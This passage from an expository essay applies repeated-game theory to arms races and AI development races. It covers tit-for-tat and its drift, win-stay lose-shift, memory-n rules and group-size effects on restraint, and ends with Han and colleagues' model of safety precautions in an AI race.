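However, the harsher threat gives a player who doubts the rival no more reason to start Safe. A player who starts Safe against a rival who starts Unsafe also ends up in the All-out phase, and both get −2 a round. If the rival goes All-out as soon as the punishment begins, this loss appears in both rows of the risk-dominance comparison and cancels, so the threshold stays at 0.6 however severe the punishment is. Restraint is now possible but a bad bet at even odds between 0.29 and 0.6, a wider range than the earlier 0.5 to 0.6.

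All-out lowers the threshold for mutual restraint, but it also makes coercion possible. With only Safe and Unsafe, every equilibrium gives each player an average of at least 1 a round. With All-out available, one side can play Unsafe in every round while the other plays Safe, for payoffs of 5 and 0, if both expect any resistance to lead to permanent All-out. By resisting, the Safe side would gain 1 once and then lose 2 in every later round, so it does at least as well by submitting whenever δ is at least 1/3.

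### Smaller breaches

A larger action set may contain milder actions as well as harsher ones. Suppose that a player can go any fraction s of the way from Safe to Unsafe and gains 2s by doing so against a Safe rival. The rival notices with probability q, and if it does, both play Unsafe for ever. The breach fails to pay if

q × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ s.

At δ = 0.8, this means q must be at least s/4. A rival deters a full breach if it would notice at least one in four, and a breach a tenth of that size if it would notice at least one in forty. Small size alone therefore doesn't make a violation harder to deter, because a smaller violation brings a smaller gain but the same punishment.

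Small breaches become a problem if they are much harder to see than large ones. Suppose the chance of detection is q = s², where s is the size of the breach as a fraction of a full one. The rival then notices a half-sized breach 25% of the time, twice what deterrence requires, but notices a breach of one tenth only 1% of the time, when deterrence requires 2.5%. Any breach smaller than a quarter leaves the cheater better off. Two rivals with these payoffs could therefore keep a ban on open testing while both cheat in small ways.

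Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin (2016), in *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, studied finer gradations of action in games where players see one another's moves perfectly. In their public goods game, two players each choose how much to invest. The total is multiplied by a factor r, between 1 and 2, and split equally, so each unit invested increases the pair's combined payoff but returns less than one unit to the investor. Investing the full amount corresponds to Safe and investing nothing to Unsafe.

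Stewart and colleagues asked whether a population that uses only two levels of investment, a high one C₂ and a low one C₁, can resist newcomers who may invest any amount at all. In a population of N players, a cooperative rule that resists every such newcomer exists if and only if

C₁/C₂ < (r − 1) / (r/2 + 1/(N − 2)).

Residents can keep out a newcomer only if they can cut their investment far enough in reply to a breach. In a large population with r = 1.2, the low level of investment must be less than a third of the high one. The limit rises to two thirds at r = 1.5 and about 89% at r = 1.8, so a mild punishment is enough when cooperation is very productive. When benefits rise in proportion to investment, the hardest newcomer to keep out is one that invests nothing, so a population that can repel outright Unsafe play can also repel partial violations, provided it sees them. Stewart and colleagues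 add that this need not hold when benefits rise unevenly.

Giving every player more levels can raise or lower earnings. In simulations of populations of 100, Stewart and colleagues compared players who could invest all or nothing with players who had 11 levels, from nothing to the maximum in steps of a tenth. At low values of r, the populations with 11 levels earned more, because more of the available rules could sustain cooperation. At high values they earned roughly 10% less, because many of the rules that resist invasion settle on an investment below the maximum, and populations stayed there. With a hundred levels, r = 1.5 and a population of 1,000, there are more than 3,000 such rules, compared with at most two when there are two levels. The counterpart in an arms race would be rivals who stay at a moderate level of arms although both would gain from going lower.

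### How tit-for-tat comes undone

The game now has two actions again, but the players can choose among more rules. At δ = 0.8, as in the earlier five-round matches, tit-for-tat players earn 15 each against one another and a lone Always Unsafe newcomer earns 9, so restraint would be stable if these were the only two rules.

An Always Safe player in a tit-for-tat population also earns 15, because neither strategy plays Unsafe first and both players therefore choose Safe in every round. With equal payoffs, players have no reason to copy or drop Always Safe, so its share rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. If that share reaches x, an Always Unsafe newcomer earns 25 against each Always Safe player and 9 against each tit-for-tat player, or 9 + 16x on average. When x is above 3/8, this is more than the 15 that the other players earn.

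| Share of Always Safe | Residents earn | Always Unsafe newcomer earns | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 9 | the newcomer dies out |
| 25% | 15 | 13 | the newcomer dies out |
| 50% | 15 | 17 | Always Unsafe spreads for a while, then dies out |
| 80% | 15 | 21.8 | Always Unsafe takes over |

The last column assumes the replicator equation, the simplest model of copying, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Always Unsafe gains by exploiting Always Safe players, and as they disappear it increasingly meets tit-for-tat and other Always Unsafe players. Whether it wins depends on how many tit-for-tat players are left by then. With these payoffs, it takes over completely only if Always Safe had drifted above 75%. If the population starts evenly split between Always Safe and tit-for-tat, the invasion fails and leaves Always Safe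 at about 23%. A failed invasion thus increases the share of tit-for-tat players and makes the population more resistant to the next invasion, which affects how often restraint collapses.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses this sequence to illustrate an indirect invasion, in which a rule that cannot invade by itself can do so after a neutral rule has entered the population.

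Mutual Unsafe play can end in the same way. In a population of Always Unsafe players, unsafe-first copying is neutral because it starts Unsafe and then copies opponents who always play Unsafe. Once it is common enough, a rule that starts with Safe can invade. García and van Veelen's example plays Safe in the first two rounds regardless of the opponent's moves, then copies. Always Unsafe exploits it in both of those rounds. An unsafe-first copier exploits it only in the first, and then both play Safe for the rest of the match. With the running payoffs and δ = 0.8, this rule earns 12 against the copiers and 3.2 against Always Unsafe, while the residents earn 5. It spreads once the copiers exceed about a fifth of the population.

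### Results that cover every rule

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) summarises a 1987 result by Boyd and Lorberbaum that no pure strategy, including tit-for-tat, is evolutionarily stable once newcomers can be of several kinds. A pure strategy is a rule that never randomises. When everyone in a population follows the same rule, many of its instructions go unused. A newcomer whose rule differs only in those instructions earns the same as everyone else until some other newcomer makes a move that brings them into use.

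Theorists therefore distinguish several grades of stability. The table follows García and van Veelen and applies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which δ is high enough and players make no mistakes.

| Grade of stability | What a common rule must do | Rules that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | earn strictly more than any rare newcomer | none |
| Neutrally stable | earn at least as much as any rare newcomer | infinitely many |
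| Robust against indirect invasions | keep others out even after neutral newcomers have drifted in | none |

García and van Veelen credit the middle result to Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak, who published it in 1995. Both restrained and unrestrained rules can be neutrally stable, so neutral stability is too weak a condition to predict whether players will show restraint.

The last row comes from *In and out of equilibrium I*, where García and van Veelen (2016) prove that for any equilibrium, some neutral newcomer can drift in and give a second newcomer an advantage. The theorem requires a high enough continuation probability and a stage game in which individual and collective interests conflict. It holds however sophisticated the rules are.

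García and van Veelen tested whether populations take these routes by simulating players whose rules were machines of unlimited size, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.75. Restraint repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the moves from one equilibrium to another in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Large populations were nearly always at an equilibrium, but they moved to a different one from time to time. Mutual Unsafe play can therefore remain an equilibrium even after the population has moved away from it, and the same is true of restraint.

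### Recovering from a mistake

So far, the players have always made the move they intended. Suppose that in round 2 one of two restrained players plays Unsafe by accident, or misreads the other's Safe move as Unsafe. The table shows what happens when the first player in each pair plays Unsafe by accident. Generous tit-for-tat copies the rival's last move but sometimes plays Safe after an Unsafe one. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S, so it plays Safe if both players made the same move in the last round and Unsafe otherwise.

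| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two generous players | Two win-stay lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe |
| 2 | **Unsafe**, Safe | **Unsafe**, Safe | **Unsafe**, Safe |
| 3 | Safe, Unsafe | Safe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Unsafe |
| 4 | Unsafe, Safe | Safe, Safe (the first player forgives) | Safe, Safe |
| 5 | Safe, Unsafe | Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe |

The tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake, which is equally likely to restore restraint or leave both players Unsafe. In a very long match with rare, random mistakes, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual restraint, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual Unsafe play. Each player averages 2.25 a round, exactly the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*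 (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) describes generous tit-for-tat as an attempt to fix this flaw, and notes that it had problems of its own, which led to win-stay lose-shift.

Players must limit how often they forgive, because a rival can exploit generosity. Let g be the probability that a player overlooks an Unsafe move. A rival who plays Unsafe for one round gains 2. With probability 1 − g, the player retaliates in the next round and the rival loses 3, or 2.4 at δ = 0.8 after allowing for the chance that the match ends first. The rival has no net gain as long as 2.4 × (1 − g) is at least 2, so players can forgive at most one violation in six without rewarding violations. At that rate, an accidental Unsafe move sets off five retaliations on average before someone overlooks one, provided the match lasts that long. If the match were certain to continue, players could forgive one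 violation in three, and the average would fall to two. Generous tit-for-tat therefore works best in long races and recovers slowly in short ones.

When one of two win-stay lose-shift players accidentally plays Unsafe, they return to Safe play after a single round of mutual Unsafe play. The player who slipped did well and repeats the move, the other changes to Unsafe, both do badly, and both change back. Against an Always Safe player, win-stay lose-shift keeps playing Unsafe after an accidental Unsafe move because it keeps earning 5. Always Safe therefore earns less than the residents and cannot drift into the population, which is how tit-for-tat was undone. Occasional mistakes thus help stabilise win-stay lose-shift, although they ruin tit-for-tat. The weakness of win-stay lose-shift is that it plays Safe every other round against a rival that always plays Unsafe. With the payoffs used here,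 that rival averages 3, as much as mutual restraint would bring.

### Longer memories

A player who remembers both moves from the last round can face four possible outcomes and choose either move after each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, not counting the opening move. Remembering two rounds allows 65,536 rules, and three rounds about 18 billion billion. Since nobody can simulate them all, *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) starts from the properties a good rule should have. The rule should stay Safe once both players are Safe, return to mutual restraint within a fixed number of rounds after a mistake, and answer a one-sided breach with a fixed number of Unsafe moves.

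They proved that every rule with these properties amounts to what they call an all-or-none rule. A player chooses Safe only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone was Safe or no one was. With k = 1 this is win-stay lose-shift. With k = 2, a slip leads to two rounds of mutual Unsafe play and then a return to Safe. For two players who give later rounds full weight, the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

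k ≥ (T − R) / (R − P),

where the right side is also the number of later rounds that players must expect for grim trigger to work. The longer the memory, the greater the temptation it can withstand.

In the running example the ratio is 1, so win-stay lose-shift barely meets the condition and fails if there is any chance that the match will stop. At δ = 0.8, remembering one more round fixes this, because two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a breach.

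Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 two-round rules by computer, with each player making a mistake 1% of the time. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player pays a cost to give the other a larger benefit. With benefits between one and ten times the cost, only 11 of the rules sustained restraint in equilibrium. All 11 were all-or-none rules, equivalents of them, or versions that punish one round late. Another 15 equilibria led to mutual Unsafe play, including grim trigger, which cannot recover from mistakes. In eight more, both players switched back and forth together between Safe and Unsafe. In a further class, players could stay in either restraint or mutual Unsafe play until a particular series of mistakes moved them from one to the other. A memory of two rounds therefore makes restraint more resilient, but other outcomes remain possible.

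Cooperation depends on what players remember as well as how much they remember. *Evolution of cooperation through longer memory*, the research institute IST Austria's summary of its own work, reports that under reasonable conditions cooperation evolves more readily when players remember two rounds instead of one. The advantage disappeared when players remembered how often others had cooperated but not when. A government that kept only a running count of its rival's violations would not know whether both sides had misbehaved in the same round, which it would need to know to follow an all-or-none rule.

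A longer memory does not necessarily help the player who has it either. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) identify rules that react to the opponent's last n moves and sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Even an opponent who remembers more can do no better than cooperate against such a rule. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) let players with simple and complex sets of rules compete. Players with the complex set often lost to those with a simpler one, although everyone did best when all players used the complex set, so choosing how complex a set to use is itself a social dilemma.

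### Short lists of rules and what stability remains

In a model with only three or four rules, an outcome can look permanent just because the rule that would undermine it is missing. Tit-for-tat looks secure if the model omits Always Safe, and Always Unsafe looks secure if the model omits the rule that starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han's race model has four rules. They include both of these potential invaders, which earn the same payoff as the established rule, but no rule that retaliates and then forgives.

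The effect of allowing more actions or rules is hard to predict. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) studies matches of known length in a population with a little mutation, where players occasionally adopt a rule at random. With a simple set of conditional cooperators, the population always has a stable resting point at the Nash equilibrium when mutation is rare enough. Adding rules that can react differently to the first round removes the stable resting point for much of the range of payoffs, which weakens the case for constant Unsafe play in this model.

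Even theorists who allow a very large set of rules can reach opposite conclusions. Schaefer contrasts two studies of players whose rules are finite machines. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), who penalized complicated machines, found that evolutionary stability leads to cooperation. Volij (2002) found that continued mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning the only one that persists under rare but recurring random shocks.

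Some forms of stability survive a large set of rules. When players make mistakes, they use instructions that would otherwise go unused, so fewer newcomers are neutral. According to Hilbe and colleagues, all-or-none rules become evolutionarily stable in the strict sense if players discount the future, but not too heavily, and remember enough rounds. A weaker standard, evolutionary robustness, requires only that a single newcomer in a population of N have no more than a 1/N chance of taking over, which is the chance it would have by luck alone. In their simulations, all-or-none rules could meet this standard even where Always Unsafe did not.

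Even where no rule is permanently stable, a population can spend much of its time in restraint. García and van Veelen regard the collapse of cooperation as unavoidable when players learn by copying success, however smart their rules. But their theorem proves only that cooperation can collapse, not that it does so often. In the preprint *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) finds that collapse can be rare. In populations of 1,000, with a 1% chance per generation that a player adopts a random rule, players with a two-round memory reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt he simulated.

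The number of available rules also mattered when Nowak restricted players to rules that never randomise, apart from rare mistakes. Players limited to the 16 rules with a one-round memory did not reach the highest payoff in any prisoner's dilemma, while players with the 65,536 two-round rules reached it in all of them. A researcher who had simulated only those 16 rules would have concluded that restraint does not last.

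Nowak attributes the loss of cooperation to the same drift that undermined tit-for-tat, in which reciprocators gradually become too lenient. Frequent mutation slows this drift in large populations by maintaining a mixture of rules, but it shortens the periods of cooperation in populations of 100. His main results also assume that matches never end. They may have some bearing on routines that spread among many firms in an industry, but two governments in an arms race have no population of a thousand imitators to slow the drift toward leniency.

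## Theory on the number of players

Every match so far has had two sides, but a real race may involve five states or a dozen companies. Whether extra players make restraint harder to sustain depends on how the benefits of restraint change as the group grows. In one common kind of game, a larger group needs less patience to sustain restraint.

### Three ways in which payoffs scale

Grim trigger works with N players much as it does with two. The condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) still applies if R is what each player earns when all are Safe, P is what each earns when all are Unsafe, and T is what a lone violator earns while the others are Safe.

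Suppose that a Safe player pays 1 into a pool and an Unsafe player pays nothing. The pool produces r = 1.6 for each unit paid in, and the players divide the result equally. Companies that fund a joint testing centre and split its hours are in roughly this position. If everyone pays, each earns R = r − 1 = 0.6, whatever the size of the group, and if nobody pays, P = 0. A lone violator receives a share of the other N − 1 payments, so T = r(N − 1)/N. Its gain over restraint is 1 − r/N, because it saves 1 and loses only its own share of what that 1 would have produced. The threshold is therefore

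δ ≥ (1 − r/N) / (r(N − 1)/N) = (N − r) / (r(N − 1)).

Now suppose that the players do not have to divide the benefit. Each Safe player still pays 1, but this gives every player, itself included, a return of m = 0.8. A state that stops testing bombs in the atmosphere spares all its neighbours some fallout, and an additional neighbour does not reduce the benefit to the rest. Full restraint earns each player R = mN − 1, a lone violator earns T = m(N − 1), and P is again 0. The violator's gain is 1 − m = 0.2 at every group size, so

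δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

With two players, this is the same game as the pool, since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With ten players, a violator still gains only 0.2 but loses 7 in every later round instead of 0.6.

In the remaining case, the players compete for a prize worth 1 that comes up again every round. They share it equally as long as all hold back, which gives R = 1/N. A violator takes all of it, so T = 1, and after a breakdown it is worth nothing to anyone, so P = 0. This gives

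δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

| Threshold for δ | 2 players | 4 players | 10 players | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with a fixed multiplier, r = 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.625 |
| Fixed return to each player, m = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Recurring prize | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |

Economists have found the falling threshold in richer models of public goods. *The effect of group size on public good provision* (Pecorino, 1999) held the level of provision fixed and found that the critical discount value converges to 0 as the group grows. Ogawa and Kawachi re-examined that result for regions that compete over taxes in *Further Analysis on Public-Good Provision in a Repeated-Game Setting*. They find that a trigger strategy supports the efficient tax rate in a large economy if one region's public goods benefit the others substantially. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model players who are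 sometimes temporarily unable to contribute, and find that growth strengthens cooperation in relatively small groups but weakens it in relatively large ones.

The recurring prize is the closest of the three to a winner-takes-all race. Each added rival reduces a player's payoff from restraint but not the payoff from violating it, so ten players must expect nine more rounds for restraint to hold, while two players need to expect only one. Restraint is still easier to sustain in this game than it would be in many real races. If rivals go on competing after a breakdown, with equal chances of winning, and each loses a tenth of the prize's value by competing, P is 1/N − 0.1 rather than 0. The threshold for two players then rises from 0.50 to 0.83. If they lose nothing by competing, no δ below 1 is high enough. Restraint also depends on the prize recurring, because a violator who wins a single,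 final prize has no later share to lose. Many models of a race among several AI teams have a prize of this kind.

### Punishing the innocent

In a two-player race, retaliation hurts the player who broke the agreement. In a pool with ten players, a member who retaliates by no longer contributing takes 0.16 from each of the nine others, only one of whom broke the agreement. If grim trigger leads everyone to stop contributing, all ten lose 0.6 a round, so nine tenths of the damage falls on players who had kept the agreement.

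Having more players weakens the grim-trigger threat. With nine Safe players and one violator, each Safe player still earns 1.6 × 9/10 − 1 = 0.44 a round, compared with 0 after cooperation breaks down. Grim trigger is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the nine would all do better if they agreed to overlook the violation, and the violator may count on that. In a two-player game, the remaining Safe player has no such reason to forgive, because playing Safe alone earns −0.2 a round.

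Players may also see only the size of the pool, from which they can work out how many members failed to pay but not which ones. A member who withholds payment to punish a violator looks the same in the total as the violator, so others may retaliate against the punisher. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin's condition that noisy signals distinguish one player's breach from another's is therefore harder to meet in a group whose members see only totals.

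Accidents also become more frequent with more players. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, cooperation under grim trigger breaks down after an average of about 50 rounds with two players, 25 with four and 10 with ten.

### Trusting everyone at once

A player deciding whether to start with Safe has to consider the chance that all its rivals will do the same. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, built a game in which group size affects only this chance. Each player earns $20 if all play Safe and $11 if all play Unsafe. A lone Unsafe player earns $29, and a Safe player earns $2 if anyone else plays Unsafe. The grim-trigger threshold is (29 − 20)/(29 − 11) = 0.5 for any number of players.

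With δ = 0.75, players expect three more rounds after the first. Starting Safe costs a player $9 in the first round whatever the others do, and earns $9 more in each later round only if every other player also uses grim trigger. Starting Safe is therefore worthwhile if the probability that they all do is at least one third. With one rival, the player needs to be 33% confident that the rival uses grim trigger. With three rivals, each judged independently, the player needs a confidence p in each such that p³ = 1/3, which is about 69%, and with nine rivals about 89%.

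The calculation changes if the players' choices are linked. A government that expects its rivals either all to follow a norm or all to ignore it needs only 33% confidence that they will follow it, however many rivals there are. Vespa and colleagues treat independent and perfectly linked beliefs as the two extremes. Martinez Martinez and Normann also keep the minimum discount factor the same for all group sizes, and expect the number of players to matter through strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do.

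The same reasoning applies to the pool and the fixed-return game. The table shows how confident a player must be in each rival for grim trigger to do as well as Always Unsafe when δ = 0.8.

| Confidence needed in each rival | 2 players | 4 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with a fixed multiplier | 8% | 63% | 89% |
| Fixed return to each player | 8% | 28% | 58% |

In the fixed-return game, as the group grows from two to ten players, the threshold for δ falls from 0.25 to 0.03, but the confidence a player needs in each rival rises from 8% to 58%. Players in a large group could therefore have enough incentive to keep an agreement but too little confidence in one another to start one.

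### Group tit-for-tat

Much of this fragility arises because grim trigger ends cooperation after a single violation. *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1988) analyses more tolerant rules. *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) describes such a rule as a group version of tit-for-tat. A player starts Safe and remains Safe as long as at least Θ members of the group were Safe in the previous round. If Θ equals the size of the group, one violation ends cooperation. A lower Θ lets it continue with some members Unsafe.

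Tolerance has a drawback, which is easy to calculate in the ten-player pool. Suppose that exactly Θ players follow the rule and the rest are always Unsafe. The arrangement then collapses if any follower leaves. A follower that leaves gains 0.84 once but loses what it was earning in each later round.

| Safe players required (Θ) | Each Safe player earns | Each Unsafe player earns | Threshold for δ |
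|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | none present | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

If six or fewer players choose Safe, they lose money even while the arrangement lasts. If seven to nine do, the arrangement can last, but every player would rather be one of the players outside it. Vespa and colleagues point out that requiring fewer than all the players to cooperate creates a second coordination problem, over who cooperates and who takes advantage. In the race for a recurring prize, tolerating some violators does not help, because a single violator takes the whole prize.

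A strict rule has more trouble becoming established. If half of a large population are reciprocators and groups form at random, a reciprocator's companions are all reciprocators in 50% of pairs, 12.5% of groups of four and 0.2% of groups of ten. Boyd and colleagues found that strict reciprocators are very unlikely to spread from very small numbers, even if relatedness makes them more likely to meet one another. Tolerant reciprocators can spread if relatedness is at the high end of estimates for human foragers, but they end up as a minority among players who never cooperate. If each contribution produces only twice what the contributor gives up, even a rule of contributing as long as a quarter of the group does cannot spread, however long the interaction lasts, because contributors get back less than they give until half the group contributes.

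These results apply less directly to states that can negotiate. A treaty can start cooperation among all its members on the same day, so reciprocators don't have to spread one by one, but the treaty must still withstand violations afterwards.

Other critics question the all-or-nothing choices in the early models. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* lets players vary their level of cooperation continuously. In a talk of the same name, Masanori Takezawa said that the results change significantly if players adjust their contributions in proportion to the others' average contribution, instead of stopping below a trigger point.

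A proportional response does not always rescue large groups, though. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, studied proportional tit-for-tat, in which the probability of playing Safe equals the share of other members who were Safe in the last round. Their players still made all-or-nothing choices, but with probabilities that varied smoothly. They also studied generous versions, which enforce a fixed relation between payoffs. Whenever the group falls short of full restraint, the others' average loss is a fraction s of the generous player's own loss. A lone Always Unsafe newcomer does better than a population of generous players once the group size n satisfies

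n > (2 − s) / (1 − s).

At s = 0.8 the limit is six players. A group of ten is safe from such a newcomer only if s is above 8/9, which leaves little room for generosity.

Hilbe and colleagues also let players use any rule with a one-round memory, and average payoffs still fell as groups grew. Win-stay lose-shift, which in a group means playing Safe only if everyone made the same move last time, did better than the generous rules but became less common in larger groups. When matches never end, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium if r is at least 2n/(n + 1), a condition the pool with r = 1.6 meets with up to four players. The strategy remains successful in larger groups if r grows in proportion to n, as it does in the fixed-return game. The researchers doubt that r grows this way in many real problems, such as managing a shared resource.

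### Group size and memory together

Longer memories made restraint more resilient in some two-player models, so they might also compensate for a larger group. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, examined both effects in a public goods game that never ends. They drew rules at random and measured what proportion of the cooperative ones could resist every newcomer that did not itself sustain cooperation. They compared this with the corresponding proportion for rules that sustain mutual Unsafe play. Larger groups lowered the proportion for cooperative rules relative to that for Unsafe rules, and longer memories raised it.

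Memory helps because it makes punishment more effective. A player who remembers several rounds can respond to a rare violation. Longer memory is less useful for enforcing mutual Unsafe play, because everyone is already Unsafe and extra punishment changes little. Longer memory also helps less in large groups, where each player's punishment has less effect.

Stewart and Plotkin then let players' memory of past rounds evolve in simulated populations of ten, where each contribution cost 1 and produced 1.2 in total. When players met in pairs, memories lengthened, cooperation became more common than defection, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in one group, memory had reached only two rounds by 50,000 generations, and defection was still more common than cooperation.

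Part of that contrast comes from the payoffs. The benefit of 1.2 is fixed in total, as in the pool, so a player saves 0.4 by not contributing in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about games where each player's return stays constant as the group grows. Its players also remember only totals, not who made each move or when. In a group of ten, one round can turn out in 1,024 ways if a player tracks each person's move, but in only 20 if it records its own move and the number of others who were Safe. IST Austria's summary reported no benefit from longer memory of totals alone, so the two models' results differ even for pairs.

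Stewart and Plotkin found that, for any given group size, cooperation is more robust in larger populations. This offers little reassurance about an arms race among all the major powers, because the group is then the whole population. In that case, the only robust cooperative rules resemble tit-for-tat, and mistakes undermine them.

### Aiming the punishment

When retaliation in a large group would hit everyone, members can try to punish the violator alone. In the race for a recurring prize, for example, ten players could exclude a violator from all later shares. The violator loses the same 0.1 a round as it would in a general breakdown, so the threshold for δ stays at 0.90. But the other nine, who would earn nothing in a breakdown, now earn slightly more than they did before the violation, so they have no reason to relent. This works only if they can identify the violator and keep it from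 the prize, which may be impossible if the violator is a company that already has the technology.

A direct sanction can lower the threshold. At δ = 0.8, exclusion reduces the violator's expected later shares by 0.4, which is less than the immediate gain of 0.9. A fine of 0.625 in the next round would make up the difference. If the group identifies the violator only half the time, the fine must be 1.75, nearly twice the value of the prize, and mistaken accusations become more damaging.

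Sanctioning also places a burden on those who do it. Each member would prefer the others to bear it, so members need to see who took part in the sanction as well as who broke the rule. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, say that people often punish free-riders together when doing so is worthwhile, whereas earlier models assumed that punishers act separately. In their account, the total burden of punishing a free-rider falls as more people join in. A member must then be able to judge beforehand whether enough others will act. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, cite laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish non-cooperators even in one-shot interactions. This tendency may ease the problem among individuals, but the data are weak evidence about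 governments.

Players can also link pairwise dealings to the group agreement. Suppose that every pair in the ten-player pool also has a trade or research exchange worth v a round to each partner. If all nine partners cut off a violator for good while continuing to contribute to the pool, the violator gains 0.84 in every round and loses 9v in every round after the first. At δ = 0.8, a v of about 0.12 is enough to deter it. Each partner gives up 0.12 a round to carry out the threat, much less than the 0.6 it would lose if the pool collapsed. Here too the partners need to know which player violated, and they must also be able to tell a partner who suspended trade as a punishment from one who did so for its own advantage.

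Coalitions can work with less information. Seven members of the pool can agree to stay Safe only as long as all seven do. If the three outsiders never contribute, the members can detect a breach from the total alone. They don't need to know who was responsible, because any breach ends the agreement. If outsiders sometimes contribute, one of their contributions can hide a member's breach, so the coalition has to monitor its own members separately.

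A coalition of only some players cannot protect a contested prize from the rest. Two blocs of five could reduce the problem to a two-player race, since a bloc that seizes the prize gives each member 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the threshold for the blocs is 0.50. A member who can seize the prize alone still faces the original threshold of 0.90. Each bloc must therefore monitor and control its own members, and it must also be able to observe the other bloc. Hilbe and colleagues list alliances, pairwise incentives and central institutions as ways to maintain cooperation in large groups, but note that all are costly and themselves need explaining.

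## Models of races with a prize, a lead or a disaster

In a plain repeated game, every round starts from the same position, but in a race the starting position changes from round to round. A team that cuts its testing this year starts next year ahead, and its rival's retaliation doesn't take that lead away. Once a team reaches the finish, there may be no later rounds for retaliation. A disaster can also end the race, for one team or for everyone.

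The risk of a shared disaster can make restraint easier to sustain. Suppose that in the running example every round with Unsafe play has a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster after which nobody earns anything more. A player who commits a breach then expects to earn less in the breakdown that follows, so grim trigger deters a breach when δ is at least about 0.45, rather than 0.5. The risk adds a punishment that no player has to carry out. A lead has the opposite effect, because it lets a player keep part of what it gained from a breach.

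### A finish line and a private disaster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two teams need W development steps to reach supremacy in some field of AI. A Safe team pays a cost c for precautions and completes one step per round, while an Unsafe team avoids that cost and completes s > 1 steps. Each round, the teams divide a market income b in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize B, much larger than b, and teams that finish together split it.

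An Unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p_r for a team that is always Unsafe and proportionally lower for a team that is Unsafe only some of the time. An inspector may also catch an Unsafe team, which then loses that round's income.

With c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and no inspection, two Safe teams each earn 1 per round and two Unsafe teams each earn 2. If only one team is Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the Safe team earns 0.6. Each round is therefore a Deadlock, but whether the whole race is one depends on the prize and the risk of disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han later used the same round payoffs.

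The teams belong to a population that copies successful strategies, and each follows one of three rules: Always Safe, Always Unsafe or tit-for-tat.

### Two thresholds in a short race

A race counts as short if the prize, spread over its rounds, far exceeds the market income. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market income is 4, which is small enough to ignore.

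Han and colleagues measure payoffs as averages per round. Two Safe teams share the prize after W rounds, which gives each B/(2W). Two Unsafe teams share it after only W/s rounds, which gives each s times as much per round, but each loses everything with probability p_r. Safe play is therefore better for both if

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W),

which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation favours the risk-dominant strategy, so the comparison gives even odds on the rival's choice. A Safe team wins half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe team wins the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, if it avoids disaster. Adding up each team's two results shows that imitation favours Safe if

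B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)),

which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them lies what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where both teams would do better under mutual restraint but imitation leads to Unsafe play. At p_r = 0.6 and W = 100, the prize gives the row player these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
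|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma, but some games in the dilemma zone are stag hunts. When p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67, an Unsafe team expects no more than 50 against a Safe rival.

| Disaster probability (s = 1.5) | The race as a whole | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|
| below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe |
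| 33% to 67% | prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | stag hunt | Unsafe |
| above 78% | stag hunt | Safe |

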